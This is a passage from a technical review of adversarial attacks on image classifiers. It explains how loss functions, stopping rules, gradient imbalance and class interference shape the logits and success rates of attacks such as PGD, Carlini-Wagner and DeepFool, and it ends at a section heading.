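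| Targeted cross-entropy | −0.997, 0.998 | −0.498, 0.502 | −0.002, 0.003 |
| Margin loss | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | −0.031, 0.125 | −0.200, 0.200 | −0.125, 0.031 |
| Probability margin | −0.005, 0.005 | −0.498, 0.498 | −0.005, 0.005 |

Untargeted cross-entropy has a small gradient with respect to the logits while the model is confident in the correct label, and a large one once the label has changed. Targeted cross-entropy does the reverse. The probability margin has a large gradient only near a tie between the correct class and its strongest rival. DLR mainly raises the rival's logit before the attack succeeds and mainly lowers the correct class's logit afterwards. If the correct class drops to exactly third place, the numerator and denominator of DLR are equal, so the loss is 1 whatever the logits are and the gradient is zero.

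These sizes matter for plain gradient steps, since a push of 0.003 moves the logits about 300 times less than a push of 1. They don't matter for sign steps if all the pushes are multiplied by the same positive number, because that doesn't change the gradient's signs. With two classes, untargeted cross-entropy, targeted cross-entropy, the margin loss and the probability margin all have pushes in the ratio −1 to 1, so they give identical sign steps.

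With three or more classes, the proportions of the pushes still matter. When the push on cat is scaled to −1, the starting pushes on dog and ship are 0.88 and 0.12 under untargeted cross-entropy, 0.94 and 0.06 under the probability margin, and 1 and 0 under the margin loss. For example, a pixel value might have a gradient of 0 for cat, 0.1 for dog and −1 for ship. Under the margin loss, the combined gradient is 0.1, so the attacker raises the pixel value. Under cross-entropy, it is 0.88 × 0.1 − 0.12 × 1, or about −0.03, so the attacker lowers the pixel value.

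A very small push becomes a serious problem under sign steps when it rounds to zero. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With a margin of 20 over a single rival, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and its push, p₁ − 1, to exactly 0. The push on the rival, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, does not round to zero because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more closely near zero. The next sign step then follows only the rival's gradient, so the attacker is no longer trying to lower the correct class's score. With a margin well above 100, the rival's push also rounds to zero and the attack stops changing the image.

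Croce and Hein demonstrated the extreme case on a CIFAR-10 model that had looked robust. They ran 100 steps of PGD with untargeted cross-entropy and a budget of 0.031, first on the original model and then on copies whose logits they had divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits made the attack much more effective, even though it never changes a label. The attack had failed on the original because of the loss and the scale of the logits, not because the model was robust to small changes.

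### The vanishing targeted gradient

Targeted cross-entropy weakens once the attack has produced the wrong label. This still matters if the attacker wants the image to fool other models too. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Logit Margin Matters*. They attacked ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the average logits of 50 attacked images after each step.

With targeted cross-entropy, the target's logit rose quickly in the first few steps, and so did the logits of the two strongest other classes. The gap between the target's logit and the other two then levelled off, and further steps lowered all three together. Weng and colleagues give 10 as an example of a gap at which this happens. In a two-class calculation, a gap of 6 gives the target a probability of 0.9975, which leaves a gradient of only 0.0025 on its logit. When the attack maximised the target's logit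 directly, both that logit and the gap kept growing. Other classes' logits also rose considerably, although the objective doesn't include them, so the pixel changes that raise the target's logit must also raise theirs.

Weng and colleagues tried three ways to keep the gap growing:

- They divided all logits by a constant, called a temperature, before computing the loss. If the loss levels off at a gap of 10, a temperature of 5 moves that point to a gap of 50.
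- They divided the logits by the current gap between the top two. The rescaled gap is then always 1, so the target's rescaled probability can never exceed 0.731.
- They maximised the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the target's weights, which removes the effect of their lengths.

They measured transfer by checking how often VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, also gave the target label to images made on ResNet-50. Maximising the target logit directly gave much better transfer than targeted cross-entropy. An earlier loss, which uses a different distance measure to enlarge the gradient, did only slightly better than cross-entropy, and its gap levelled off as well. Weng and colleagues also report that their rescaled losses transferred better than earlier methods on ImageNet.

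*Logit Margin Matters* attributes the levelling-off to the vanishing gradient, but this can't be the whole explanation for attacks that use sign steps, as most attacks of this kind do. A sign step has the same size however small the gradient is, and at a logit gap of 10 the gradient is still too large to round to zero. A temperature also changes how the downward push is divided among the other classes. Suppose the target is ship, which already leads with a logit of 10, against 4 for cat and 2 for dog. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes cat down 7.4 times as hard as dog, but at a temperature of 20 the ratio is only 1.1. With 1,000 classes, a high temperature spreads the downward push so thinly that hardly any falls on any one rival, which is close to maximising the target logit alone. This fits the paper's curves, where a temperature of 20 gave almost the same trajectory as the target-logit objective.

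### Where the attack stops

Two attacks with the same objective can also produce very different scores if one stops at the first wrong label and the other continues. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos divide attacks into two groups on this basis in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. Minimum-confidence attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method and PGD, use the whole budget to lower confidence in the correct label as far as possible.

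DeepFool belongs to the minimum-norm group. To find the nearest boundary, the attacker treats the scores as linear at each step. Written in logits and for the L2 distance, the step to the boundary with class j is:

r = (z₁ − zⱼ) · (gⱼ − g₁) / ‖gⱼ − g₁‖²

The direction gⱼ − g₁ is the one the margin loss would give, with a push of −1 on the correct class and 1 on class j. The fraction sets the length so that, in a linear model, the two classes would end with equal scores. The attacker repeats the step until the label changes and then, in the version that Wiyatno and colleagues describe, multiplies the total change by 1.02 to make sure the image is misclassified. If the logits were linear and the starting margin were 6, the wrong class would end 0.12 ahead, with a confidence of about 0.53. Wiyatno and colleagues cite results in which DeepFool needed changes five times smaller than the fast gradient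 sign method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ten times smaller on ImageNet.

The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack also minimises the size of the change, so its final image should lie close to the boundary, with its two highest logits nearly equal. Hot/Cold ends near the boundary too, because Rozsa and colleagues move the image along their chosen direction in growing steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halve the last interval to find the nearest point with a wrong label.

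In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker chooses the final lead in advance. For a targeted attack, the quantity to minimise is:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image. The second term falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and c sets its weight relative to the distance. It stops falling once the target's logit leads by κ, the confidence parameter. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library, adds κ inside the maximum, so the term is zero exactly when the target's logit exceeds every other by at least κ. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes another library, gives the untargeted version, in which the correct class's logit has to fall κ below the largest other logit.

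Beyond a lead of κ, only the distance term still has a gradient, so the attacker gains nothing by going further and the best image has a lead of almost exactly κ. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) draws the same conclusion, that κ directly influences the confidence in the wrong label. The lead fixes a range for that confidence. It is highest when only one rival matters and lowest when all the rivals are equally close. For ten classes, the range is:

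| κ | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |

An attacker can therefore use the same objective on the same model to produce a wrong label with a confidence of 0.5 or 0.9999. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) calls images made with a large κ "high-confidence adversarial examples". Carlini and Wagner found that such images, made to attack an ordinary network, also fooled a network defended by defensive distillation.

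PGD has no such limit on the lead and normally runs until it has taken all its steps. Auto-PGD, a version that Croce and Hein developed, adjusts its step size automatically and returns the image with the highest loss it has found, which again favours images far past the boundary. If the logits change linearly along a fixed direction, the wrong class's final lead is the original margin times (ε/ε₀ − 1), where ε₀ is the smallest budget that changes the label. For the cat picture, with ship staying at 2 and the cat and dog logits moving equally fast:

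| Budget as a multiple of the smallest successful one | Cat logit | Dog logit | Confidence in dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 6.94 | 7.06 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.997 |

Even PGD leaves two nearly equal logits when it can barely get an image misclassified within the budget. Comparing attacks at one fixed budget therefore mixes easy images that end with extreme scores and difficult ones that end with close scores.

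The MNIST averages in the previous section are consistent with the stopping rule being important. The largest logit fell much further after DeepFool, which changes the image least, than after the basic iterative method. DeepFool stops near a tie, when the correct class's logit has fallen and the winning class's logit has only just caught up with it. An attack that continues past the tie can raise the winning logit again. This would explain the difference, although the attacks also differed in their objectives and budgets.

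### One large step or many small ones

If the logits were exactly linear and the pushes kept their proportions, one step of 8 would give the same image as four steps of 2. Goodfellow and colleagues tested how close a real network comes to being linear. They moved an image of the digit 4 along the direction of the fast gradient sign method and plotted the logits of all ten digits against the step size. Each logit followed a series of straight segments. The wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of step sizes, and the predictions became very extreme as the steps grew. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the same near-linearity to predict, from the gradients at the clean image, how large a change the attacker needs, and compares this prediction with the true minimum for every MNIST test image.

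A single large step keeps the proportions that the pushes have at the clean image, while many small steps concentrate the attack on the strongest rival. In the example, untargeted cross-entropy initially gives ship 12% of the total upward push. With small steps, ship's share falls as dog gains, to 0.7% at the tie and 0.03% once dog leads by 6.

Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the one-step MNIST attack described in the first section on two further networks, with the same budget:

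| Model | Test images mislabelled | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, a type of deep network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Shallow radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A radial basis function network gives a class a high score only near a learned centre, so its confidence drops when an image moves away from all the centres. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of images after a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1, and its average confidence in the wrong labels was 96.6%.

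These measurements are evidence against a strong form of the objective view. The attack was the same in all four rows, yet the average confidence ranged from 1.2% to 97.6%. The objective and stopping rule set the confidence only when the rule refers to the logits, as κ does. When the attacker just uses up a budget, the model determines how far the scores move.

### Comparisons of objectives

In the largest comparisons, sign-step attacks succeeded more often with some objectives than with others. Apart from rounding effects, this shouldn't happen if the objectives differ only in the size of their gradients. Croce and Hein tested three losses on 43 models that researchers had trained to resist attacks under the max norm. The best version of PGD left an average of 54.84% of test images correctly labelled with untargeted cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. With Auto-PGD,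 the figures were 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Under the L2 distance, the differences were slight.

Xie and colleagues compared four objectives on 29 of the most robust models available to them. Each attack ran for 100 steps, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They report the share of all test images that each model still labelled correctly. For the first model in each of their lists, the table converts these figures into success rates, the share of initially correct images that the model mislabelled after PGD.

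| Data set and model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin loss | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 20.7% | 22.8% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 35.9% | 41.6% | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 23.9% | 23.5% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

The probability margin did best on all 29 models, although its starting push is almost as weak as cross-entropy's. This is further evidence that the proportions of the pushes matter more than their size. Cross-entropy directs some of the attack at weaker rivals throughout, while the margin loss ignores them from the start. The probability margin includes them at first and drops them as the strongest rival catches up with the correct class. Xie and colleagues give a similar explanation, that their loss combines the exploration of untargeted cross-entropy with the focus of the targeted version. Their full attack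 adds a first stage that raises the rival's probability or lowers the correct class's probability separately, an idea from the margin decomposition attack.

In the 2026 conference paper *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity changed the objective during the attack. They used one loss for Auto-PGD's initial gradient calculation and another for its main loop, with 100 steps in total. The success rates below come from their accuracy figures for three wide residual networks, with a budget of 8/255 under the max norm and 128/255 under L2.

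| Data set and distance | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | DLR, then cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm | 24.0% | 26.2% | 26.8% | 24.8% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, max norm | 42.6% | 50.1% | 51.8% | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 11.3% | 11.9% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 12.1% |

The targeted attack tries several target classes in turn, which makes it stronger but slow. On the first model it took 1,938 seconds, compared with 276 for cross-entropy followed by DLR. Starting with cross-entropy gave most of the targeted attack's advantage in about a seventh of the time. Another variant first takes a few steps using the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the tenth-ranked class. When the correct class still leads, these steps lower the scores of the correct and tenth-ranked classes and raise those of the third- and fourth-ranked classes. This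 variant raised the success rate on the first CIFAR-10 model slightly more, to 27.0%.

Antoniou and colleagues also found that alternating between losses within one run of PGD beat every single-loss version on all 25 robust models they tested. Their analysis suggests that changing the loss takes the attack through more distant intermediate images.

These comparisons show that the objective changes which images an attacker finds, but they measure success, not logits. They also cover mostly robust models, where the differences are a few percentage points. There is much less direct evidence about the scores, and it comes mainly from Weng and colleagues' 50 images and Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step tests. For most attacks, the final confidence has to be calculated. In the table below, derived values for attacks that use their whole budget assume the linear cat example and a budget twice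 the smallest that succeeds.

| Attack | Push on the correct class | Push on the wrong class | Final confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | p₁ − 1, fixed at the clean image | pⱼ for every wrong class | 79.3% to 97.6% on standard softmax and maxout models; 1.2% on a radial basis function network | Measured |
| PGD, untargeted cross-entropy | p₁ − 1, grows after success | pⱼ, increasingly on the leader | 99.7% | Derived |
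| PGD, targeted cross-entropy | −p₁, fades after success | 1 − pₜ on the target, fades after success | 99.7% | Derived |
| PGD, margin loss | −1 | 1 on the strongest rival | 99.7% | Derived |
| PGD, probability margin | Strongest near the tie | Strongest near the tie | 99.7% | Derived |
| PGD, target logit | 0 | 1 on the target | 99.7% | Derived |
| PGD, difference-of-logits ratio | Weaker before success than after it | Stronger before success than after it | No typical value, because the loss ignores the scale of the logits | Derived |
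| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | −1 until the tie if the correct class is the strongest rival | 1 on the target until the tie | At most about 50% | Derived |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | −1 while the correct class is the strongest rival | 1 on the target until it leads by 10 | Above 99.9% with ten classes | Derived |
| DeepFool | −1 | 1 on the class with the nearest boundary | About 53% | Derived |
| Fast adaptive boundary attack | Depends on the boundary it approaches | Depends on the boundary it approaches | About 50% | Derived from its aim |
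| Hot/Cold | Minus its original logit | The target's original logit, without its sign | About 50% | Derived |

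## The view that the model's internal geometry sets the scores

Attacks with the same objective, budget and number of steps can produce very different scores on two models. In the formula Δz ≈ η K q, the matrix K differs from model to model. It describes how sensitive each logit is to the pixels and how much the logits respond to the same pixels. On the third view, these differences explain the final scores better than the search method or the objective does.

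### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss, max zⱼ − z₁, is the strongest wrong logit minus the correct one, so the attacker can increase it by raising the first or lowering the second. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of these two terms. Ma and colleagues point out that the two terms may require opposite changes to the same pixel. The term with the larger gradient then sets the direction of the change, even when following the other term would have led to a wrong label. They call this imbalanced gradients.

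Their example has one input value, x, and two classes. The input starts at x = 0 with the correct label, class 1, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and 2. At the start, raising z₂ requires a move to the left, while lowering z₁ requires a move to the right. The gradient of z₁ is larger, so an attacker who follows the margin loss ends at 2, where the label is still correct. The wrong label lies at −2. Ma and colleagues draw the curves without formulas, but these functions behave in the same way:

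For x ≥ 0: z₁ = 3 − x and z₂ = 1 − 0.5x

For x < 0: z₁ = 3 − x − 0.25x² and z₂ = 1 − 0.5x + 0.75x²

| x | Correct logit z₁ | Wrong logit z₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| −1 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 0 (start) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin loss has a slope of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the start, so the attacker moves right. Both logits fall, but the correct one falls faster, so the margin shrinks to 1 without changing sign. An attacker who only raises z₂ moves left and succeeds, although the correct logit rises from 3 to 4 on the way. An attacker using the margin loss would also succeed from any starting point left of −0.25, so a random start would succeed 44% of the time in this example.

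An image has thousands of input values, and the two terms can conflict at some of them and agree at others. Ma and colleagues therefore define a gradient imbalance ratio, which counts only the values where the terms conflict. They sort these by which term has the larger gradient and add up the absolute values of the combined gradient in each group. If r₁ is the total where the wrong logit dominates and r₂ the total where the correct logit dominates, then:

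GIR = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

Here is an example with four pixel values:

| Pixel value | Gradient of the largest wrong logit | Gradient of minus the correct logit | Sum | Dominant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | Correct logit |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Correct logit |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Wrong logit |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | None, because the signs agree |

This gives r₁ = 0.3, r₂ = 1.0 and a ratio of about 3.3. A ratio of 1 means the conflicts balance out. The ratio doesn't show which term is dominant, and it describes the model only at the current image. A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a model is easy to attack, since MART, one of the more robust models in the study, had a higher ratio than two much weaker ones.

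To test whether imbalance matters in practice, Ma and colleagues ran PGD-20 on all the CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 8/255 and four objectives: cross-entropy, the full margin loss, and each of the margin loss's two terms alone. On a network with ordinary adversarial training, each term alone did worse than the full margin loss, as one would expect when half the information is left out. On four other defended models, raising the largest wrong logit alone beat the full margin loss. Cross-entropy did about as well on those four models as lowering the correct logit alone, which suggests that the correct-class term dominated the cross-entropy gradient too. The search method and objectives were the same throughout, so the difference in ranking came from the models.

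### An attack that succeeds by raising the correct class

One of the four models, AdvInterp, provides a counterexample to the idea that an attacker has to lower the correct logit. Ma and colleagues took a clean CIFAR-10 image and computed the sign step that lowers its correct logit fastest. They then moved the image along this line in both directions and recorded the margin loss:

x* = x + α · sign(∇ₓ(−z₁))

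For positive α, the direction a greedy attacker would choose, the margin loss stayed flat. For negative α, which initially raises the correct logit, the loss increased steeply. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attack on this image can succeed if it increases the correct logit. A wrong logit then has to rise even faster, as in the one-dimensional example.

The counterexample is a single image and a single line through it. The graph shows only the margin between the two logits, so it doesn't show how far the correct logit had risen when the label changed. The PGD-20 comparison doesn't show how common such cases are, because Ma and colleagues report success rates for that experiment, not logit changes, and an attacker who raises only the wrong logit may still lower the correct one as a side effect. But the example shows that the direction that lowers the correct logit fastest can be the wrong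 one for an attacker to follow.

### Margin decomposition

Ma and colleagues used this finding to build a two-stage attack called margin decomposition. The attacker first optimizes one term of the margin loss alone, then continues from the resulting image with the full loss. The attack restarts several times from random points, and the first stage alternates between raising the largest wrong logit and lowering the correct one.

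The first stage takes the first 20 of the 100 steps. Within each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks towards zero along a cosine curve. With a budget of 8, the first step is 16, the eleventh 8 and the twentieth about 0.1. Large early steps can carry the image out of the region where the gradient is misleading, just as a step of 1 to the left would in the one-dimensional example. On AdvInterp, the attack lowered accuracy by 45.18 percentage points, but by only 44.53 without the second stage and 43.17 with the stages reversed.

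Ma and colleagues tested 17 defended models and counted a model as susceptible if margin decomposition lowered its accuracy by over 2 points more than the best earlier untargeted attack did. Six models qualified, and a seventh fell just short at 1.96 points. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each of the six still labelled correctly, with ordinary adversarial training for comparison. The last two columns come from multi-targeted attacks, which try each wrong class in turn and take ten times as many steps.

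| Training method | PGD | Best earlier untargeted attack | Margin decomposition | Best earlier multi-targeted attack | Multi-targeted margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvInterp | 73.05 | 50.85 | 45.07 | 37.53 | 37.54 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 44.89 | 42.16 | 37.29 | 36.72 |
| Bilateral | 61.20 | 44.73 | 39.39 | 38.55 | 37.03 |
| Sensible | 60.61 | 46.32 | 39.91 | 35.94 | 34.87 |
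| Max-margin | 47.96 | 46.39 | 43.82 | 41.72 | 41.45 |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36 | 19.36 | 17.32 | 16.58 | 16.63 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.32 | 45.32 | 44.70 | 44.52 | 44.49 |

The first four models looked much more robust than ordinary adversarially trained models under PGD but were less robust under the stronger attacks. Three of them use label smoothing, which replaces the usual training targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with less extreme values. With a smoothing parameter of 0.5 and ten classes, the usual version sets the target to 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each wrong class. A model that matched these targets exactly would have a margin of ln 11, or about 2.4, over every wrong class. Ma and colleagues argue that training all the wrong classes towards the same score also flattens their gradients, which leaves the correct class's gradient dominant.

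They tested this by training the same wide residual network with and without smoothing. Without adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but margin decomposition still reduced it to 0%. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. The gain in robustness was therefore almost entirely an artefact of the attack. The explanations for the other three models are more speculative. Ma and colleagues suggest that max-margin and sensible training also even out the wrong classes, because they stop altering a training image once it reaches a set margin or loss, and that JARN-AT1 shrinks the wrong classes' gradients directly.

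These models also allow a partial test of the greedy view, because momentum makes an attack depend less on the current gradient. On three of the four most imbalanced models, an attack with momentum left more images correctly labelled than plain PGD did (73.25% against 72.48% on AdvInterp, for instance). On the fourth, momentum helped considerably. Running 100 random restarts of 400 steps reduced AdvInterp's accuracy only to 70.70%, so the misleading region must be much wider there than in the one-dimensional example. Changing the objective was enough to fix the problem, which adding momentum or restarts was not.

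### What later attacks found

Multi-targeted attacks close most of the gap in the table, even without margin decomposition. Ma and colleagues' ensemble of attacks improved on AutoAttack, the standard ensemble by Croce and Hein, by at most 0.40 points. The imbalance is thus a weakness of particular combinations of model and objective, and an attacker can overcome it by trying enough targets.

Antoniou and colleagues later compared margin decomposition with their own method, which switches between losses during a run. With the same step sizes and 100 steps, switching did better on 13 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 models, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. When they used one loss throughout, no single loss was best on all 25 models in the study. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD with cross-entropy left 66.67% of images correctly labelled, compared with 60.40% for PGD with the margin loss. On another,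 the figures were 46.28% with cross-entropy and 47.44% with the margin loss.

Xie and colleagues report that their two-stage attack outperformed existing single attacks, including margin decomposition, on leading robust models. Its first stage works on one probability at a time, but this separates the two terms much less than it appears to. With logits of 10, 4 and 2 for cat, dog and ship, raising only the dog probability pushes the dog logit up by 0.0025 and the cat logit down by 0.0025, which is almost exactly the direction of the margin loss. An attack that hardly separates the terms could do so well only if imbalance was a minor problem on most of the models they tested, which were stronger than the six above.

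### The same attack on 42 models

Defended models are a special case because their training may distort the gradients an attacker uses. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 pretrained image models of many designs. They left the feature extractors unchanged, trained a new final layer for each on 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked the same 994 images with an L2 budget of 0.25. On one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the initially correct images kept their label after 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% did after 200. On another, DINO ViT-S/16, the same increase in steps lowered that share by only 2.0 percentage points.

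To explain such differences, Huang and colleagues break down the fall in the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival on the clean image. Let M be the original margin and L the largest fall that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the budget. D₁ is the actual fall after one large step, and Dₖ the largest fall found with k small steps or the single large one. They define:

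λ = M/L, κ = (L − D₁)/L, ρ = (Dₖ − D₁)/L

The first is the original margin in units of the predicted fall. The second, κ, measures how far the single step falls short of the prediction, and ρ, which they call drift, measures how much the small steps add. The remaining margin is L(λ + κ − 1 − ρ), which is just M − Dₖ written another way. Two images can have the same margin after an attack for different reasons:

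| | M | L | D₁ | Dₖ | κ | ρ | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear response | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Curved response | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

When an image's response to the attack is nearly linear, small steps lower the margin no more than one large step does. When the response is curved, the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide and small steps recover what one large step misses, so further steps may well lower the margin more. Huang and colleagues compared these two kinds of image on one vision transformer, choosing images with similar original margins and a similar total fall in margin after 10 steps. After 200 steps, 91.7% of the images with a nearly linear response kept their label, compared with only 33.3% of those with a curved response.

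The pattern also holds between models. A model's median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the share of images it lost between 10 and 200 steps. The share that survived the first 10 steps had almost no correlation with this later loss (−0.006). The effect of taking more steps therefore depends on how strongly the model's margin curves around the image. These measurements cover only the margin, so they can't show whether the correct logit fell or the rival logit rose.

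### Interference between class directions

An attack also changes the scores of classes that are neither the correct one nor the target. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace these changes to the final layer, where each class's weights form a direction in the space of features. If there are more classes than dimensions, these directions can't all be at right angles, so moving the features along one of them changes the scores of other classes. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition, and the side effects are called interference.

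The toy classifier from the first section, with weights (2, 1) for cat, (0, 3) for dog and (1, −1) for ship, has three classes but only two features, so its classes must interfere. The direction that raises dog relative to cat fastest is the difference between their weights, (−2, 2). If an attacker could move the features directly along it from (2, 1), the labels would tie at (1.5, 1.5):

| Class | Logit at the start | Logit at the tie | Change |
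|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Ship | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The ship logit falls twice as far as the cat logit, although the attacker's objective doesn't mention ship. When an attack moves the features along the difference between the weights of the new class k and the correct class j, the logit of any class i changes in proportion to:

wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

A third class keeps its score if its weights overlap equally with those of the original class and the class the attack switches to. Every third class meets this condition if all the weight vectors have the same length and every pair forms the same angle. With ten classes, this arrangement requires at least nine dimensions. It would produce the result Xuan and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, where the other logits barely changed, even if greedy steps played no role.

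The number of dimensions alone doesn't determine the changes. Stevinson and colleagues compare two models with three classes in two dimensions, whose first two class directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They place the third class at (1, 1)/√2 in model A and at (1, −1)/√2 in model B. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the changes per unit of movement along (−1, 1) are:

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
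|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Model B | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

The same attack has no effect on class 3 in one model and lowers it more than the correct class in the other.

A real attacker changes the inputs and not the features. Stevinson and colleagues first solve this problem for a network of two linear layers, in which a matrix Wₑ turns the input into features and a second matrix turns the features into logits. Their Proposition 1 gives the change δ, within an L2 budget, that raises class k most relative to class j:

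δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The change δ moves the features by Wₑδ, so the gap between the two logits changes by (wₖ − wⱼ) · Wₑδ, which is the inner product of δ with Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). For a given length of δ, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as that vector. The δ that widens the gap most therefore changes each input value in proportion to the inner product of that value's direction in feature space with wₖ − wⱼ.

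They tested the prediction on an artificial task in which each class has its own group of input values and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest sum. This makes the true label easy to recompute after an attack, so they counted only attacks that changed the model's chosen class but not the true label. They compared the changes PGD found with the predicted ones using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and about 0 for a random one.

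| Classes | Feature dimensions | Cosine between PGD and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

Close agreement is expected here because, in a linear network, the margin loss between two fixed classes has exactly the predicted gradient at every step. An attacker using that loss would reach a cosine of 1. The measured cosine probably falls short of 1 partly because the attacker's loss also depends on the scores of other classes.

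Changing the amount of interference is a stronger test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack of this kind. In a separate experiment with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four classes per dimension. The arrangement of the classes also determined whether an attack on one model worked on another. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between models whose training data had led to nearly the same arrangement, but 5% of the time between models trained on uncorrelated inputs, whose arrangements varied.

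### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers that had a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final layer, using ordinary images. For each successful attack, they calculated two lists with one number per class. The input profile is gᵢ · δ, the dot product of each logit's gradient at the clean image and the change to the image. The latent profile is wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ), which depends only on the final layer's weights. They left out the correct and adversarial classes, whose values the attack largely fixes, and correlated the two profiles across the remaining classes.

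In their example, an attack makes the model label a truck as a car. The input profile is positive for car, as expected, but it is also positive for ship and negative for horse. The profile estimates the changes in the logits, rather than measuring them, by assuming that each logit is linear in the pixels. The actual changes may differ once the image has moved. The example therefore shows that the attack's pixel changes tend to raise the ship score and lower the horse score, but it doesn't show the final scores.

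The two profiles agree closely when the bottleneck is narrow and much less when it is wide:

| Data set | Dimensions = 20% of classes | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

For CIFAR-10, the first column corresponds to a bottleneck of two dimensions and the last to one of ten. Some agreement between the two profiles follows from the set-up, because both depend on the same final-layer weights and a narrow bottleneck leaves few directions for the features to move in. Differences in accuracy may also complicate the comparison, since the transformer labelled only 58.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly with two dimensions, against 89.3% with ten. But ResNet-50, a convolutional network, was 94.5% accurate even with two dimensions, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the bottleneck widened.

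Interference can also arise without a deliberate bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to reduce the number of dimensions a network uses. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in a transformer's features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

However, reducing interference didn't make the image classifiers robust. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12 as the bottleneck widened, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. This fits Stevinson and colleagues' claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. For these networks, interference better explains which other classes an attack affects than why the attack succeeds.

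### Smaller logits after adversarial training

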